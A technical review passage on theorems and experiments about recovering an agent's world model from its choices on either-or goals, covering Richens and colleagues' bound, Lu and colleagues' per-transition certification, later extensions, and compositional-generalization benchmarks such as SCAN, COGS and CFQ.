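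The demanding assumption is that the failure rate δ holds for every goal, though Richens and colleagues note that the proof uses only a small set of goals, about n either-or goals for each transition. Even so, for most agents no single failure rate can hold at all depths. Lu and colleagues proved that if a deterministic policy depends only on the present state and the goal, and is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1 some goal is deep enough to break the bound. Small shortfalls compound over many sub-goals, as Slip's mistakes did over many moves.

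Checking δ is also more work than finding the switch. The examiner has to run the agent on the goals many times and compare its success rate with the best possible one, which depends on the true probability. This is practical in a simulated house that the examiner built, but much less so in an environment where nobody knows that probability.

### Rare and certain outcomes

When an outcome is rare, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. Suppose turning the key sets off an alarm one time in a thousand. For 100 tries and δ = 0.2, the bound is 0.0035, three and a half times the true probability, so an agent that acts as if the alarm never goes off is well within it.

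In 100 tries, the chance of no alarm is about 90%, so a perfectly informed robot commits to "at most 0 alarms". A robot that acts as if there were no alarm does the same. Their choices first differ at 693 tries, a goal of depth 1,387, when at least one alarm becomes more likely than none. So an examiner worried about a rare accident can't take good performance on shorter goals as evidence that the agent has allowed for it.

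At the other extreme, the bound is zero if the true probability is 0 or 1. An agent with any failure rate below 1 never commits to an outcome that cannot happen, so its choices identify impossible and certain transitions exactly.

### Why one-step goals are not enough

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Theorem 2 rules out any other way of learning transition probabilities from one-step goals. Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent performs optimally on every goal it has to meet immediately after its first action, its choices put no limit on any transition probability.

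For goals like these, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If the robot toggles the door instead of pushing it, we can infer only that it considers toggling at least as likely to work. It might give toggling a probability of 0.9 and pushing 0.1, or 0.5 and 0.4. It might also give both the same probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, since either choice is then optimal.

This is the mathematical reason to use multi-step tests. An examiner could set the robot a thousand one-step tasks, see it choose the best action every time, and still not know whether it acts on a probability of 0.9 or 0.5 for the lock. Repeating the action produces a count that depends on this probability, and the examiner can compare that count with a known threshold.

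### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents for each of 11 run lengths, ranging from 500 to 10,000 random moves. The agents learned the transition probabilities from these moves, then planned optimally with what they had learned. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices. The options were simpler than the pair above: a certain number of successes in a row or a certain number of failures in a row.

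This table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for three of the run lengths.

| Random moves in training | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

At every depth and run length, the agents failed some goals completely, so their worst-case δ was 1 and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. Richens and colleagues found that the method still worked. Its error fell roughly as one over the square root of the maximum goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04.

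In each row of the table, asking the same agent deeper questions soon stops reducing the error. The procedure appears to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes, which probably account for the remaining error. In 10,000 random moves, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the last row.

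Each agent in the experiment had an explicit world model and planned optimally with it. This made the agents' beliefs easier to recover, because there was a definite set of numbers to find and no planning errors to obscure them. Language-model agents have no explicit world model, and they make planning errors.

### True probabilities or the agent's own

Theorem 1 shows that if the robot does well enough on these goals, its choices reveal how often the lock really turns. An examiner looking for unsound parts of the robot's knowledge already knows this rate. They want to find out what rate the robot acts on, especially if it is wrong.

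The robot Gap acts as if a locked door would open without a key. When offered the either-or goal for opening the door without a key, it commits to "more than r times" for every r below N. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to Gap because its failure rate is 1, but its choices still make the mistake obvious.

Richens and colleagues cover this case by measuring δ against the agent's own world model instead of the real environment. The agent's policy then has to come within δ of the best possible chance of success, as calculated from that model. The theorem still holds, and the procedure recovers the agent's own model with the same limit on the error. The examiner has to assume that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it, but not that the model is right.

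The two versions lead to different conclusions from the same switch. Suppose the lock turns nine times in ten, but the robot, given nine tries, switches at r = 7. It has chosen an option with a 23% chance over one with a 77% chance, so its δ is at least 0.71. At that δ, the original theorem guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.19 of the true 0.9. An examiner who instead assumes that the robot always takes the option its own model favours can infer from the switch that it acts on a probability between 0.71 and 0.82. Finding errors therefore requires assuming that the agent is consistent, and when the agent is failing, there is no good score to support that assumption.

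Representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's from 1954, are an older way to assign beliefs to an agent. They show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it had particular beliefs and were maximising expected utility. Richens and colleagues object that such a theorem may assign a world model even to a policy that acts at random, which needs no knowledge of the environment. Savage's theorem also requires a preference order over all the actions, whereas a policy shows only the agent's most preferred action.

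Lu and colleagues show how misleading a fitted model can be. If an agent does badly on a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a different world model in which the same behaviour counts as good, and at least one of that model's transition probabilities must be wrong by more than a certain amount. For instance, the robot that rings the bell instead of using the key could be wrong about either the lock or the owner. The switching test avoids this ambiguity because both options depend on the same unknown probability. Lu and colleagues use the same idea to give guarantees for single transitions.

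Even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened under a different action. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves this using a construction similar to the following example. A lock opens half the time whether a robot turns the key clockwise or anticlockwise. In one house, the lock's hidden position on each try either allows both directions or blocks both. In another, exactly one direction works on each try. The transition probabilities are the same in both houses, but after a failed clockwise turn, an anticlockwise turn on the same try would have worked only in the second house.

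### Planning errors that look like ignorance

A robot may act on the right probability, 0.9, but miscalculate the chance of eight or more successes in nine tries. It may then switch at 7 and appear to be acting on a lower probability. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions where an agent performs badly, because they can't tell whether the cause is its planning or its world model.

Richens and colleagues suggest that in such cases interpretability methods, which look for a world model in the network's internal activations, may succeed where theirs fails. But those methods need access to the activations, and researchers usually train a separate decoder to read them, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the agent or the decoder.

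An examiner can partly check the result by repeating the test with a different number of tries. A robot that switches at 7 in nine tries acts on a probability between 0.71 and 0.82, so with 19 tries it should switch at 14, 15 or 16. If it switches at 11, either its probability isn't fixed or its arithmetic is wrong. Agreement between the tests is weaker evidence, since a robot that always makes the same kind of miscalculation could also pass.

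### Goals that nobody would normally set

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object that the goals in Theorem 1, such as making a lock open at most seven times in nine, feel unnatural. They study a more common goal, where the agent maximizes a reward that depends on its state. They ask how much an observer who knows nothing about the environment would learn about it from seeing one optimal policy.

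An optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, for any reward that isn't the same in every state. The policy picks one of m actions in each state, and every possible policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. Describing that environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so one optimal policy reveals very little about most of them. The calculation assumes that the observer starts with no reason to favour one action over another.

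This result partly supports the objection. An agent can be perfect at one ordinary job while its policy contains only a small part of a world model, so Theorem 1 does not show that every successful agent has a full one. Richens and colleagues had already suggested in their original paper that other sets of tasks would probably also be enough to recover the probabilities, and left finding them to future work. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) gives an intermediate result, that agents able to bring about certain intended outcomes, whatever the task, must have a partial predictive model.

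The objection matters less to an examiner, who can set strange goals on purpose. But strange goals add another possible cause of failure. A language-model agent that chooses badly between "at most seven" and "more than seven" may have misunderstood the question, and the examiner would then learn little about the lock from the switching point.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many real agents choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents if δ is below one half. This kind of test needs that limit because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and the examiner learns nothing from its choices. When δ is below one half, the agent has to favour the better option whenever the gap between the two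 is large enough, and the examiner looks for the point where its preference changes. With 100 tries and δ = 0.2, the error bound for the lock that turns nine times in ten rises from 0.034 to about 0.059. The examiner also has to repeat each question to estimate how often the agent chooses each option.

Cifuentes then shows that the same result holds when the agent sees only part of the state. Surprisingly, it holds even for a completely blindfolded robot, because the goals have no deadline. A blindfolded robot that moves at random will eventually turn the key at the door as many times as the goal requires. Its only real decision is the first move, for which it has to know the odds. The goals still refer to true states, so the robot may succeed without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if time mattered or if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe.

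Another of Cifuentes's results uses simpler goals. "At most seven in nine" covers many sequences of success and failure, and the two options together cover all 2⁹ = 512. Cifuentes uses just two sequences, as Richens and colleagues did in their experiment. In one, the lock opens on all of a certain number of tries, and in the other, it fails on all of a different number. For deterministic agents that see the full state and have δ below one half, the error is of order log n / n.

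The simpler goals make the agent's competence harder to check. In the original test, the better option always has at least a one-half chance of success. With the simpler goals, that chance can be far lower. For example, a lock that opens 73 times in 100 has about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of opening 100 times in a row. An examiner could still ask the agent to choose between the options, but could not measure its failure rate on such a goal by running the agent.

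### Average failures and bets with known odds

Nayebi replaces the failure rate that has to cover every goal with an average over the goals in the test, and allows random choices. This fits the experiment by Richens and colleagues better, since their agents did well on average but failed some goals completely. In one version of the bound, the average error over all transitions is at most

1.73/√N + 1.5 × (average failure rate) + a term of order 1/N.

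The middle term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. An average failure rate of 0.04 leaves a possible error of 0.06 at any depth, because the agent could be failing completely on 4% of the goals. An examiner also can't tell from an average over all transitions which prediction is wrong.

In Nayebi's test for agents that see only part of the state, the examiner fixes a series of actions, and the agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow. Suppose the robot has to bet on whether it will find the key in a closed box. It should bet "yes" whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so a yes-or-no bet can't distinguish the two. Nayebi proves that even optimal answers to every bet of this kind do not always determine the probabilities.

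The solution is to let the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with known odds. If the robot prefers the box to a lottery that wins 75% of the time, but not to one that wins 85%, it acts on a probability between those values. The lottery provides the known threshold that the original test gets from repeated tries, so the bet can be about a single action.

With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most twice the average failure rate plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an agent that never chooses wrongly, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05. If the average failure rate is 0.02, this bound rises to about 0.21, so the guarantee is useful only for agents that rarely choose wrongly.

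Nayebi also shows that such agents need memory. Suppose the robot has looked into the box, and the right bet depends on what it saw. If its memory doesn't distinguish two cases that call for different bets, it has to bet the same way in both and will often lose in one of them. An agent that rarely loses such bets must therefore remember the distinctions those bets depend on.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take another approach to hidden states by assuming that the environment can return to its starting point, so the examiner can recreate a history and question the agent about it repeatedly. They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must have a model that predicts what it will observe. The resets don't have to be exact. Accepting approximately the right situation adds a small,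 bounded error but greatly reduces the number of attempts needed.

| Result | How the agent may choose | What it sees | What the result still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | deterministically | full state | one failure rate below 1 on all the test goals |
| Cifuentes, random choices | at random | all or part of the state | failure rate below ½; goals about true states, with no deadline |
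| Cifuentes, simpler goals | deterministically | full state | failure rate below ½ on goals with very low chances of success |
| Nayebi, repeated tries | at random | full state | low average failure rate; error limited only on average |
| Nayebi, lotteries | at random | part of the state | lotteries with known odds; very low average failure rate |
| Goyal and Yadav | optimally | part of the state | resets to the same or a similar situation |

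## Certifying knowledge one transition at a time

Theorem 1 assumes that one failure rate holds for a whole family of goals. Lu and colleagues assume instead that every real agent knows some parts of its environment well and others badly, and they look for the individual transitions that an agent has right. Their examiner takes one transition, such as the key turning the lock, and gives the agent a series of either-or goals about it. The examiner certifies the transition if the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability.

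### Why one failure rate cannot cover every goal

Suppose the robot's chance of fetching the key and opening the door is 95% of the best possible chance. If it must do this 14 times, going back to the start after each round, the chances multiply, and its chance of success falls to 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, of the best possible. With 45 rounds, it falls below 10%. In general, an agent that falls short by a fraction γ on one task has at most (1 − γ)ᴺ of the best possible chance on N repetitions. Its shortfall therefore exceeds any allowed failure rate δ once N is larger than ln(1 − δ) / ln(1 − γ).

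The proof assumes that the agent approaches each round exactly as it approaches the single task. The result might not apply to an agent that learned from earlier rounds or behaved differently because it knew the task was long. The result does not contradict Theorem 1, which fixes the depth in advance.

Even at a fixed depth, a single goal that the robot always fails raises its δ to 1, however well it opens the door.

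### Goals that depend on one transition

Lu and colleagues call a set of goals specific to a transition if the best possible chance of success on each goal depends on that transition's probability and no other. "Try the lock nine times and have it open exactly seven times" is specific to the lock. It sets no deadline for getting back to the door between tries, so a slippery floor delays the robot without lowering its chance of success. "Take the key, open the door and reach the square within 30 moves" is not specific to the lock, because a slippery floor would also lower the best possible chance.

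This isolation applies only to the best possible robot. A real robot that gets lost between tries will fail the goal whatever it knows about the lock, so the examiner looks only at its first move. The goals must also refer to something that differs between states. Cifuentes gives the limiting case, in which every state looks the same to the agent and the goals mention only what it sees. The best policy is then the same whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can recover the probabilities from the agent's choices.

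The earlier switching test used the options "at most r" and "more than r". Lu and colleagues use exact counts instead. For each r from 0 to 8, the robot can succeed in either of two ways:

- turn left first, and then have the lock open exactly r times in nine tries, in any order;
- turn right first, and then have it open exactly r + 1 times.

For a lock that turns 73 times in 100, the chances near the switch are as follows.

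| r | Chance of exactly r | Chance of exactly r + 1 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 25% | exactly 6 |
| 6 | 25% | 29% | exactly 7 |
| 7 | 29% | 20% | exactly 7 |

A robot that acts on a probability of 0.73 and always picks the more likely option switches from "exactly r + 1" to "exactly r" at r = 7. With n tries and a probability p, it switches at the smallest r for which (r + 1)/(n + 1) is greater than p.

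### The algorithm

The examiner picks a transition, a number of tries n and a failure rate δ below one half. They also need the true probability, or a very good estimate of it, as a reference. The procedure then runs like this:

1. Start with an interval from 0 to 1 for the probability, and no switch on record.
2. For each r from 0 to n − 1, offer the agent the two options and note its first move.
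3. If it chooses "exactly r", lower the top of the interval to (r + 1) / (n + 1 − δ(n − r)), unless the top is already lower. The first r at which this happens is the switch, r*.
4. If it chooses "exactly r + 1", raise the bottom of the interval to (r + 1)(1 − δ) / (n + 1 − (r + 1)δ), unless the bottom is already higher.
5. After the last question, issue a certificate if there is a switch on record and the true probability lies inside the interval.
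6. For a certified transition, report the estimate (r* + 0.5) / (n + 1).

The limits in steps 3 and 4 come from the definition of the failure rate. An agent with failure rate δ may choose "exactly r" only if that option's chance is at least 1 − δ times the other's. After cancelling the common factors in the two binomial probabilities, this condition becomes

(r + 1)(1 − p) ≥ (1 − δ)(n − r)p,

and solving for p gives the limit in step 3. The limit in step 4 comes from the same condition with the options exchanged.

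With nine tries, δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.73, the possible results include these.

| Switch at | Interval | Estimate | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.35 | no |
| 6 | 0.57 to 0.72 | 0.65 | no |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.75 | yes |
| 8 | 0.78 to 0.91 | 0.85 | no |

The procedure also catches agents that contradict themselves. Suppose the robot answers eight of the nine questions correctly but wrongly chooses "exactly 2" at r = 2. The interval's upper bound drops to 0.32 while its lower bound still rises to 0.68, so no probability fits and the robot gets no certificate. This strictness makes the test hard to use on agents that choose partly at random, which Lu and colleagues leave to future work.

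Testing very likely outcomes takes more tries. If the lock turns 95 times in 100, a perfect robot offered nine tries chooses "exactly r + 1" every time. The examiner then has no switch to record and can't issue a certificate, so it must use at least 20 tries. For outcomes that are certain or impossible, Lu and colleagues go back to "at most" and "more than", and refuse a certificate if the agent ever commits to an option that cannot happen.

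A certificate covers only the agent's choices, because the examiner never runs the goals to the end. A robot could choose correctly between "exactly 7" and "exactly 8" and then never touch the lock. Checking δ by running the goals is even more work here than with the earlier options. With 100 tries and a true probability of 0.73, even the most likely count occurs only 9% of the time. To detect a relative shortfall of 1%, the examiner would have to distinguish 9.0% from 8.9%, which takes hundreds of thousands of runs.

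### How large the error can be

For a certified transition, Lu and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ and the true probability P satisfy

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + (δ / (1 − 2δ)) × P(1 − P).

The first term comes from the spacing between possible switches, which shrinks as the number of tries grows. The second comes from the agent's freedom to choose a slightly worse option. In the nine-try example the two terms are 0.063 and 0.025, so the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.087. The interval gives a slightly better limit of 0.073.

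Only the first term shrinks with more tries. The bound for this lock is 0.031 at 100 tries, and no number of tries brings it below 0.025 unless δ is smaller. The bound of Richens and colleagues has no such floor. At δ = 0.1, their bound for this lock is larger at first but becomes the smaller of the two beyond about 310 tries.

The floor exists because neighbouring exact counts are almost equally likely when there are many tries. With 100 tries, "exactly 71" is 92% as likely as "exactly 72", so a robot with δ = 0.1 can pick the wrong one. It could switch anywhere from 71 to 75 and still get its certificate. If the options were "at most r" and "more than r", a robot with the same δ could switch only at 73. The same failure rate is therefore a weaker condition on the new goals than on the old ones. Richens and colleagues already had a 1/n term in their faster rate for small δ. Lu and colleagues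 add an explicit formula that is tight at moderate depths, and a way to apply it to one transition without assuming anything about the rest.

### The 20-state experiment

Lu and colleagues tested the algorithm in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, much like the one Richens and colleagues used. They trained ten agents on 4,000 random moves each, had them plan optimally with what they had learned, and applied the test to 100 randomly chosen transitions with true probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

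At n = 100 and δ = 0.01, they compare the new bound of 0.67% with a figure of 5.31% for the older theorem. These are different quantities, because 5.31% is the gap between the older bound and the measured error. The same gap for the new bound is 0.35%, so the measured error is about 0.3% and the older bound is about 5.6%.

The two bounds also refer to different depths. In the new formula, n is the number of tries, and 100 tries make a goal of depth 201. In the older formula, n is the depth, and the reported figures fit a depth of 100, which allows only about 50 tries. At depth 201, the older bound would be about 4.0%. The new bound is still smaller, but by a factor of about six rather than the eight that the reported figures imply.

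Certificates were rare at strict settings. This table gives the share of the tested transitions that received one.

| δ | 25 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

Lu and colleagues report that certified transitions had much lower errors than uncertified ones, and that errors fell as goals got deeper. The certification rule makes this nearly inevitable because it keeps a transition only if the true value lies in a narrow interval around the estimate.

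In 4,000 random moves, an agent tries each combination of state and action about 40 times, which leaves a typical error of 0.06 in its estimate of a probability of 0.2. For a certificate at δ = 0.01 and 100 tries, the true probability has to lie in an interval about 0.013 wide. If estimates miss by random amounts of the typical size, about 8% of them will qualify. With 25 tries, the interval is about 0.042 wide and about 26% will qualify. Both figures are close to the shares reported in the table. Most of these certificates therefore probably went to transitions where the agent's sample happened to come out close to the truth, rather than to ones it had learned especially well. The certified estimates are still accurate, but the experiment gives little support to the claim that the filter separates mastery from "fragile heuristics".

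The results of a further test, in an Atari-based world with 100 states, are hard to reconcile with the theorem. At δ = 0.01 and n = 100, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.8%, but the average error is 5.3%, and it rises with depth instead of falling. Lu and colleagues say that these results support their main qualitative claims, but transitions that meet the theorem's conditions could not have an average error this large.

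### Key and door, pen and paper

The second main experiment used a maze of 25 by 25 cells, or 625 states, in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. The agent learned from 30,000 random moves, about ten for each combination of cell and move. Lu and colleagues ran the test with δ = 0.1 and n = 100, then placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent planned the shortest route according to its own model. It fetched the key and opened the door along a nearly optimal path, but on the way to the pen and paper it kept walking into walls and often got stuck in loops.

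This result is consistent with certificates marking places where planning is safe, but it is weak evidence. Lu and colleagues give no success rates, and they chose the positions after seeing which transitions had passed. The two tasks also had entirely different routes, with most of the route to the key and door certified and few certificates in the regions on the way to the pen and paper. The agent could therefore have failed anywhere on the route to the pen and paper, including in cells it had rarely visited in training. Swapping the objects in the same maze, or repeating the comparison over many mazes, would show how well the certificates themselves predict success.

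Even when every step of a route is certified, the route as a whole has a weaker guarantee than each step. A lemma in the paper shows that over t moves, a plan's real chance of success differs from the chance calculated with a slightly wrong model by at most t times the largest error in any one move. If each of 20 moves has an error of at most 0.031, the limit is 0.62, which is too loose to be much use. If the error is at most 0.0067 per move, the limit is 0.13.

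### Uncertified does not mean unknown

If the lock turns 73 times in 100 and the robot switches at 3, the robot gets no certificate. The cause may again be bad planning or a misread goal rather than a wrong probability.

An agent can fail certification even when its prediction is more accurate than that of an agent that passes. A robot that acts on 0.69 is off by 0.04 but switches at 6 and fails, while one that acts on 0.79 is off by 0.06 but switches at 7 and passes. Both predictions are sound if the allowed error is 0.1. An examiner should therefore record the switch and its interval for every transition tested, not just whether the transition passed. The published algorithm returns estimates only for certified transitions, but Lu and colleagues drew their map of the maze using a version that returns estimates for every transition.

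Theorem 3.3 puts a figure on the negative result mentioned earlier, that an agent's failures can count as good behaviour in a rival world. If the agent falls short of the best chance by more than a fraction γ on every goal in a set, but by at most a smaller fraction δ in the rival world, then at least one transition probability differs between the two worlds by more than

(γ − δ) × best chance / ((2 − δ)n).

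For γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, a best chance of 0.9 and n = 10, this is about 0.02.

The proof covers less than the theorem claims. It assumes that a rival world exists and works out how far it must be from the real one, but it never constructs one in which the agent's choices are good. For some failures, no such world exists. If the goal is "turn left now" and the robot turns right, it fails in every possible world, so the examiner can rule out a false belief about the lock as the cause. The lemma behind the formula also treats n as a number of moves, so it leaves out goals without a deadline, such as those in the certification test. The theorem still serves as a warning that failures on a set of goals are often compatible with several false beliefs, or with none, and that an examiner has to separate these possibilities with further tests.

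### Certified by coincidence

An agent can also get a certificate for knowledge it doesn't have. Suppose a robot has learned nothing about locks, drawers or slippery floors and treats every uncertain outcome as an even chance. In the nine-try test, it considers "exactly 4" and "exactly 5" equally likely. If it breaks the tie by choosing the lower count, it switches at 4. With δ = 0.1, the interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.53, and the robot gets a certificate for every transition whose true probability happens to fall in that range.

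Deeper goals reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 100 tries, the interval for this robot is still 0.47 to 0.53. If true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the robot would earn certificates on about 15% of transitions in the nine-try test and 6% in the 100-try test. An examiner can use these figures as a baseline. The agents in the 20-state experiment did much better, earning certificates on 29.2% of transitions with the same δ and 100 tries.

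However, those agents also had a default, because Lu and colleagues had them assign a probability of 0.05 to each of the 20 next states for any action they had never tried in a state. At δ = 0.1 and 100 tries, a guess of 0.05 gets a certificate wherever the true probability is between about 0.045 and 0.066. An agent could thus be certified for an outcome it had no evidence about.

Replacing the lock doesn't expose a guess if nobody tells the robot. If the new lock turns 85 times in 100, the robot that assumes one half still switches at 4, and a robot that had carefully learned the old lock's rate would also keep its old switch point. The results in *EvoBelief* (2026) show the same difficulty. In its door-and-key world, only one of three keys works, and halfway through 40 episodes the working key changes without notice. Agents with a frozen world model rarely succeeded in the two main versions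 of this world. But those versions also had unexpected rules, such as a box that lifts only when the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty, so the failures don't show whether a frozen model had been learned or guessed.

The change becomes informative if the robot first gets a chance to learn. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) proposes a suitable design, in which an agent explores an environment without reward and then must act in a challenge environment derived from it. An examiner could fit a new lock, let the robot try it for a while, and then repeat the either-or questions. A robot that learns from experience would move its switch to match each lock, while one that assumes an even chance would stay at 4. With three locks whose rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 1, the robot that stays at 4 would have about a 0.3% chance of passing all three.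 A good result would show that the robot can learn a lock's rate, but would not prove that it earned its first certificate by learning.

A failure in a changed environment is harder to interpret. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the original one. Suppose a lamp above the door always lights when the lock opens. A robot can predict both perfectly without knowing whether the lamp's circuit releases the lock or the lock switches on the lamp. It needs to know this only if someone unplugs the lamp. If the robot then fails, its earlier predictions may still have been sound.

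A simpler method is to compare the robot's switches across many transitions in the original house. If it switches at 4 for the lock, the drawer and the floor, the one certificate among them is probably a coincidence. This doesn't require a new environment, but the examiner also needs the switches from the uncertified transitions.

### The need for a reference

All of this depends on knowing the true probability, which the examiner can read directly from a simulator. Outside a simulator, Lu and colleagues suggest estimating it from logged data or targeted measurements. It takes roughly 270 tries of a lock to establish with 95% confidence that its rate of 0.73 lies between 0.68 and 0.82. Matching the precision of the 0.67% bound takes about 17,000 tries. If the examiner uses the same logs that the agent learned from, the agent and the reference may share an error, which the examiner would then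 certify as correct.

Lu and colleagues stress that only the filtering step uses the reference, since the switch gives an estimate without it. But an estimate from an unfiltered switch is not guaranteed to be close to the truth. It shows at most what the agent acts on, and only if the agent is consistent. Lu and colleagues leave certification from behaviour alone to future work.

### Which transitions to test

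At 100 tries, each transition takes 100 questions. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions, so testing them all would take 200,000 questions. Most of those would test transitions that no sensible route uses, so an examiner can begin with the bottlenecks. Lu and colleagues suggest training agents in the same order, concentrating on suspected bottlenecks and gradually enlarging the certified set.

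A sound prediction at a bottleneck doesn't ensure that the agent will use it. *seqBench* (2025) tested language models on route-finding problems with locked doors. Llama-4 Maverick rarely invented rooms or facts, but it left out more of the necessary steps as the required path grew longer. Gemini-2.5-Flash sometimes skipped the detour to collect a key it needed. A model may correctly predict that a locked door needs its key and still make a plan that never fetches it. Models also made more errors at the first steps of longer problems, so a model that handles a bottleneck in a short task may miss the same bottleneck in a long one.

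### Partial world models from affordances

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* similarly describes knowledge in pieces, but takes a different approach. An *affordance* is a combination of a state and an action in which the action does what the agent intends. For example, "pick up the block" is an affordance for a robot arm next to an uncovered block, but not for an arm across the room, which would close on nothing. A *partial world model* makes predictions only for affordances. The actions can be whole manoeuvres, such as moving a block to a given place.

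The main theorem replaces the strict failure rate with a softer condition. On a random task, the agent's chance of success may fall more than ζ below the best possible chance with probability at most q. For afforded actions, the error in the probability recovered from its choices is then at least φ + ε with a probability of at most

ρⁿᵉ / (1 − ρ), where the exponent is n × ε, φ = ½√((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)).

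In the proof, n is again the number of tries. With 100 tries, ζ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the error stays below about 0.105 with at least 97% probability.

The proof finds the switching point that contradicts the fewest of the agent's answers to all the either-or questions. This tolerates errors better than the algorithm of Lu and colleagues, in which one wrong answer can leave the interval empty. An examiner could use the proof's method for any agent that makes occasional mistakes.

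The guarantee assumes that large shortfalls on different tasks are independent. This is reasonable for an agent like Slip, whose mistakes are scattered, but not for an agent with a false belief, whose mistakes occur together. If the lock turns 73 times in 100 and the robot acts as if the probability were 0.35, it chooses the worse option on all 38 questions from r = 35 to r = 72. Under independence with q = 0.05, such a run would practically never happen. The theorem therefore excludes by assumption the kind of error an examiner is looking for.

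The experiments test a different benefit, faster search. A language model had to predict the results of a simulated robot arm's actions as it moved blocks close to each other. In the full version, the model predicted the result of any action. In the partial version, it first listed the possible actions, following rules such as "a block can move only if nothing is on top of it", and the search considered only those. With three blocks, the full version found no rewarding state in its four simulations and never finished within ten steps. The partial version needed 2.75 simulations on average to find one and finished in five steps. When a hand-written program correctly listed the possible actions instead, this fell to two steps.

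With more blocks, the partial version kept its advantage, but the advantage became less certain. With five blocks, the average reward was 1.56 for the partial version and 0.79 for the full one. With seven blocks, the averages were 0.21 and −0.84, and the standard deviation for the partial version was 0.62. Each figure comes from only four runs. These rewards don't measure how accurate the language model's predictions were, and nobody asked it the either-or questions, so the experiments don't test the theorem.

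In a three-block task where the search used the simulator itself as a perfect world model, errors in the list of possible actions still caused complete failures. An agent can correctly predict the outcome of every action and still never consider the one it needs. All its transitions would be certified, and only a task that requires the agent to find the action for itself would reveal the problem.

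## Testing known parts in new combinations

Lu and colleagues' certificates require a list of transitions and a reference probability for each one. An examiner who gives a language model a question or a planning task usually has neither. To tell whether the model failed to combine the parts or lacked one of them, the examiner first has to establish that it knows each part. The examiner can control the training data so that the model has seen every part but not certain combinations, or test each part before the whole task.

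### Holding out combinations

A person who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) asked whether neural networks can do the same. They created SCAN, a small artificial language in which each command stands for a sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice and run" means JUMP JUMP RUN. In one version of the test, the training data include "jump" only on its own, alongside many combinations of other verbs, such as "walk twice". The networks are then tested on combinations with "jump". In *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, Baroni (2019) reports that recurrent networks, a common type at the time, scored 100% when the commands were split at random between training and testing, but 12.5% on the combinations with "jump".

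In COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a model has to turn English sentences into formulas. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula must mark the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the food. The test sentences put familiar words and phrases in positions they never had in training. For example, "hedgehog" may appear only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, scored 96–99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds and 16–35% on the held-out combinations, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026).

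CFQ (Keysers et al., 2019) pairs questions, such as "Who directed Elysium?", with database queries that answer them. A program splits the pairs into training and test sets so that single words and grammar rules are about equally common in both, while their combinations differ as much as possible. Three types of network that scored above 95% on a random split averaged below 20% on these splits.

Because the training data contained every part, researchers read these low scores as composition failures. Later work traced some of the low scores to the benchmarks. SCAN has only a handful of verbs, so it gives a network little evidence that verbs are interchangeable. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) recounts that Transformers became almost perfect on the "jump" test when researchers added more verbs in 2022. The paper's own experiments suggest that COGS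 also understated what Transformers can do, because its training data had too little variety in the noun phrases under test.

SCAN can also be too easy. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) found that simple models handled a new verb fairly well without access to their own previous outputs, because each action in a SCAN answer depends little on the others. A 2023 comparison found that benchmarks of this kind rank models differently, so they probably don't all measure the same ability.

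### Held-out combinations in 2026

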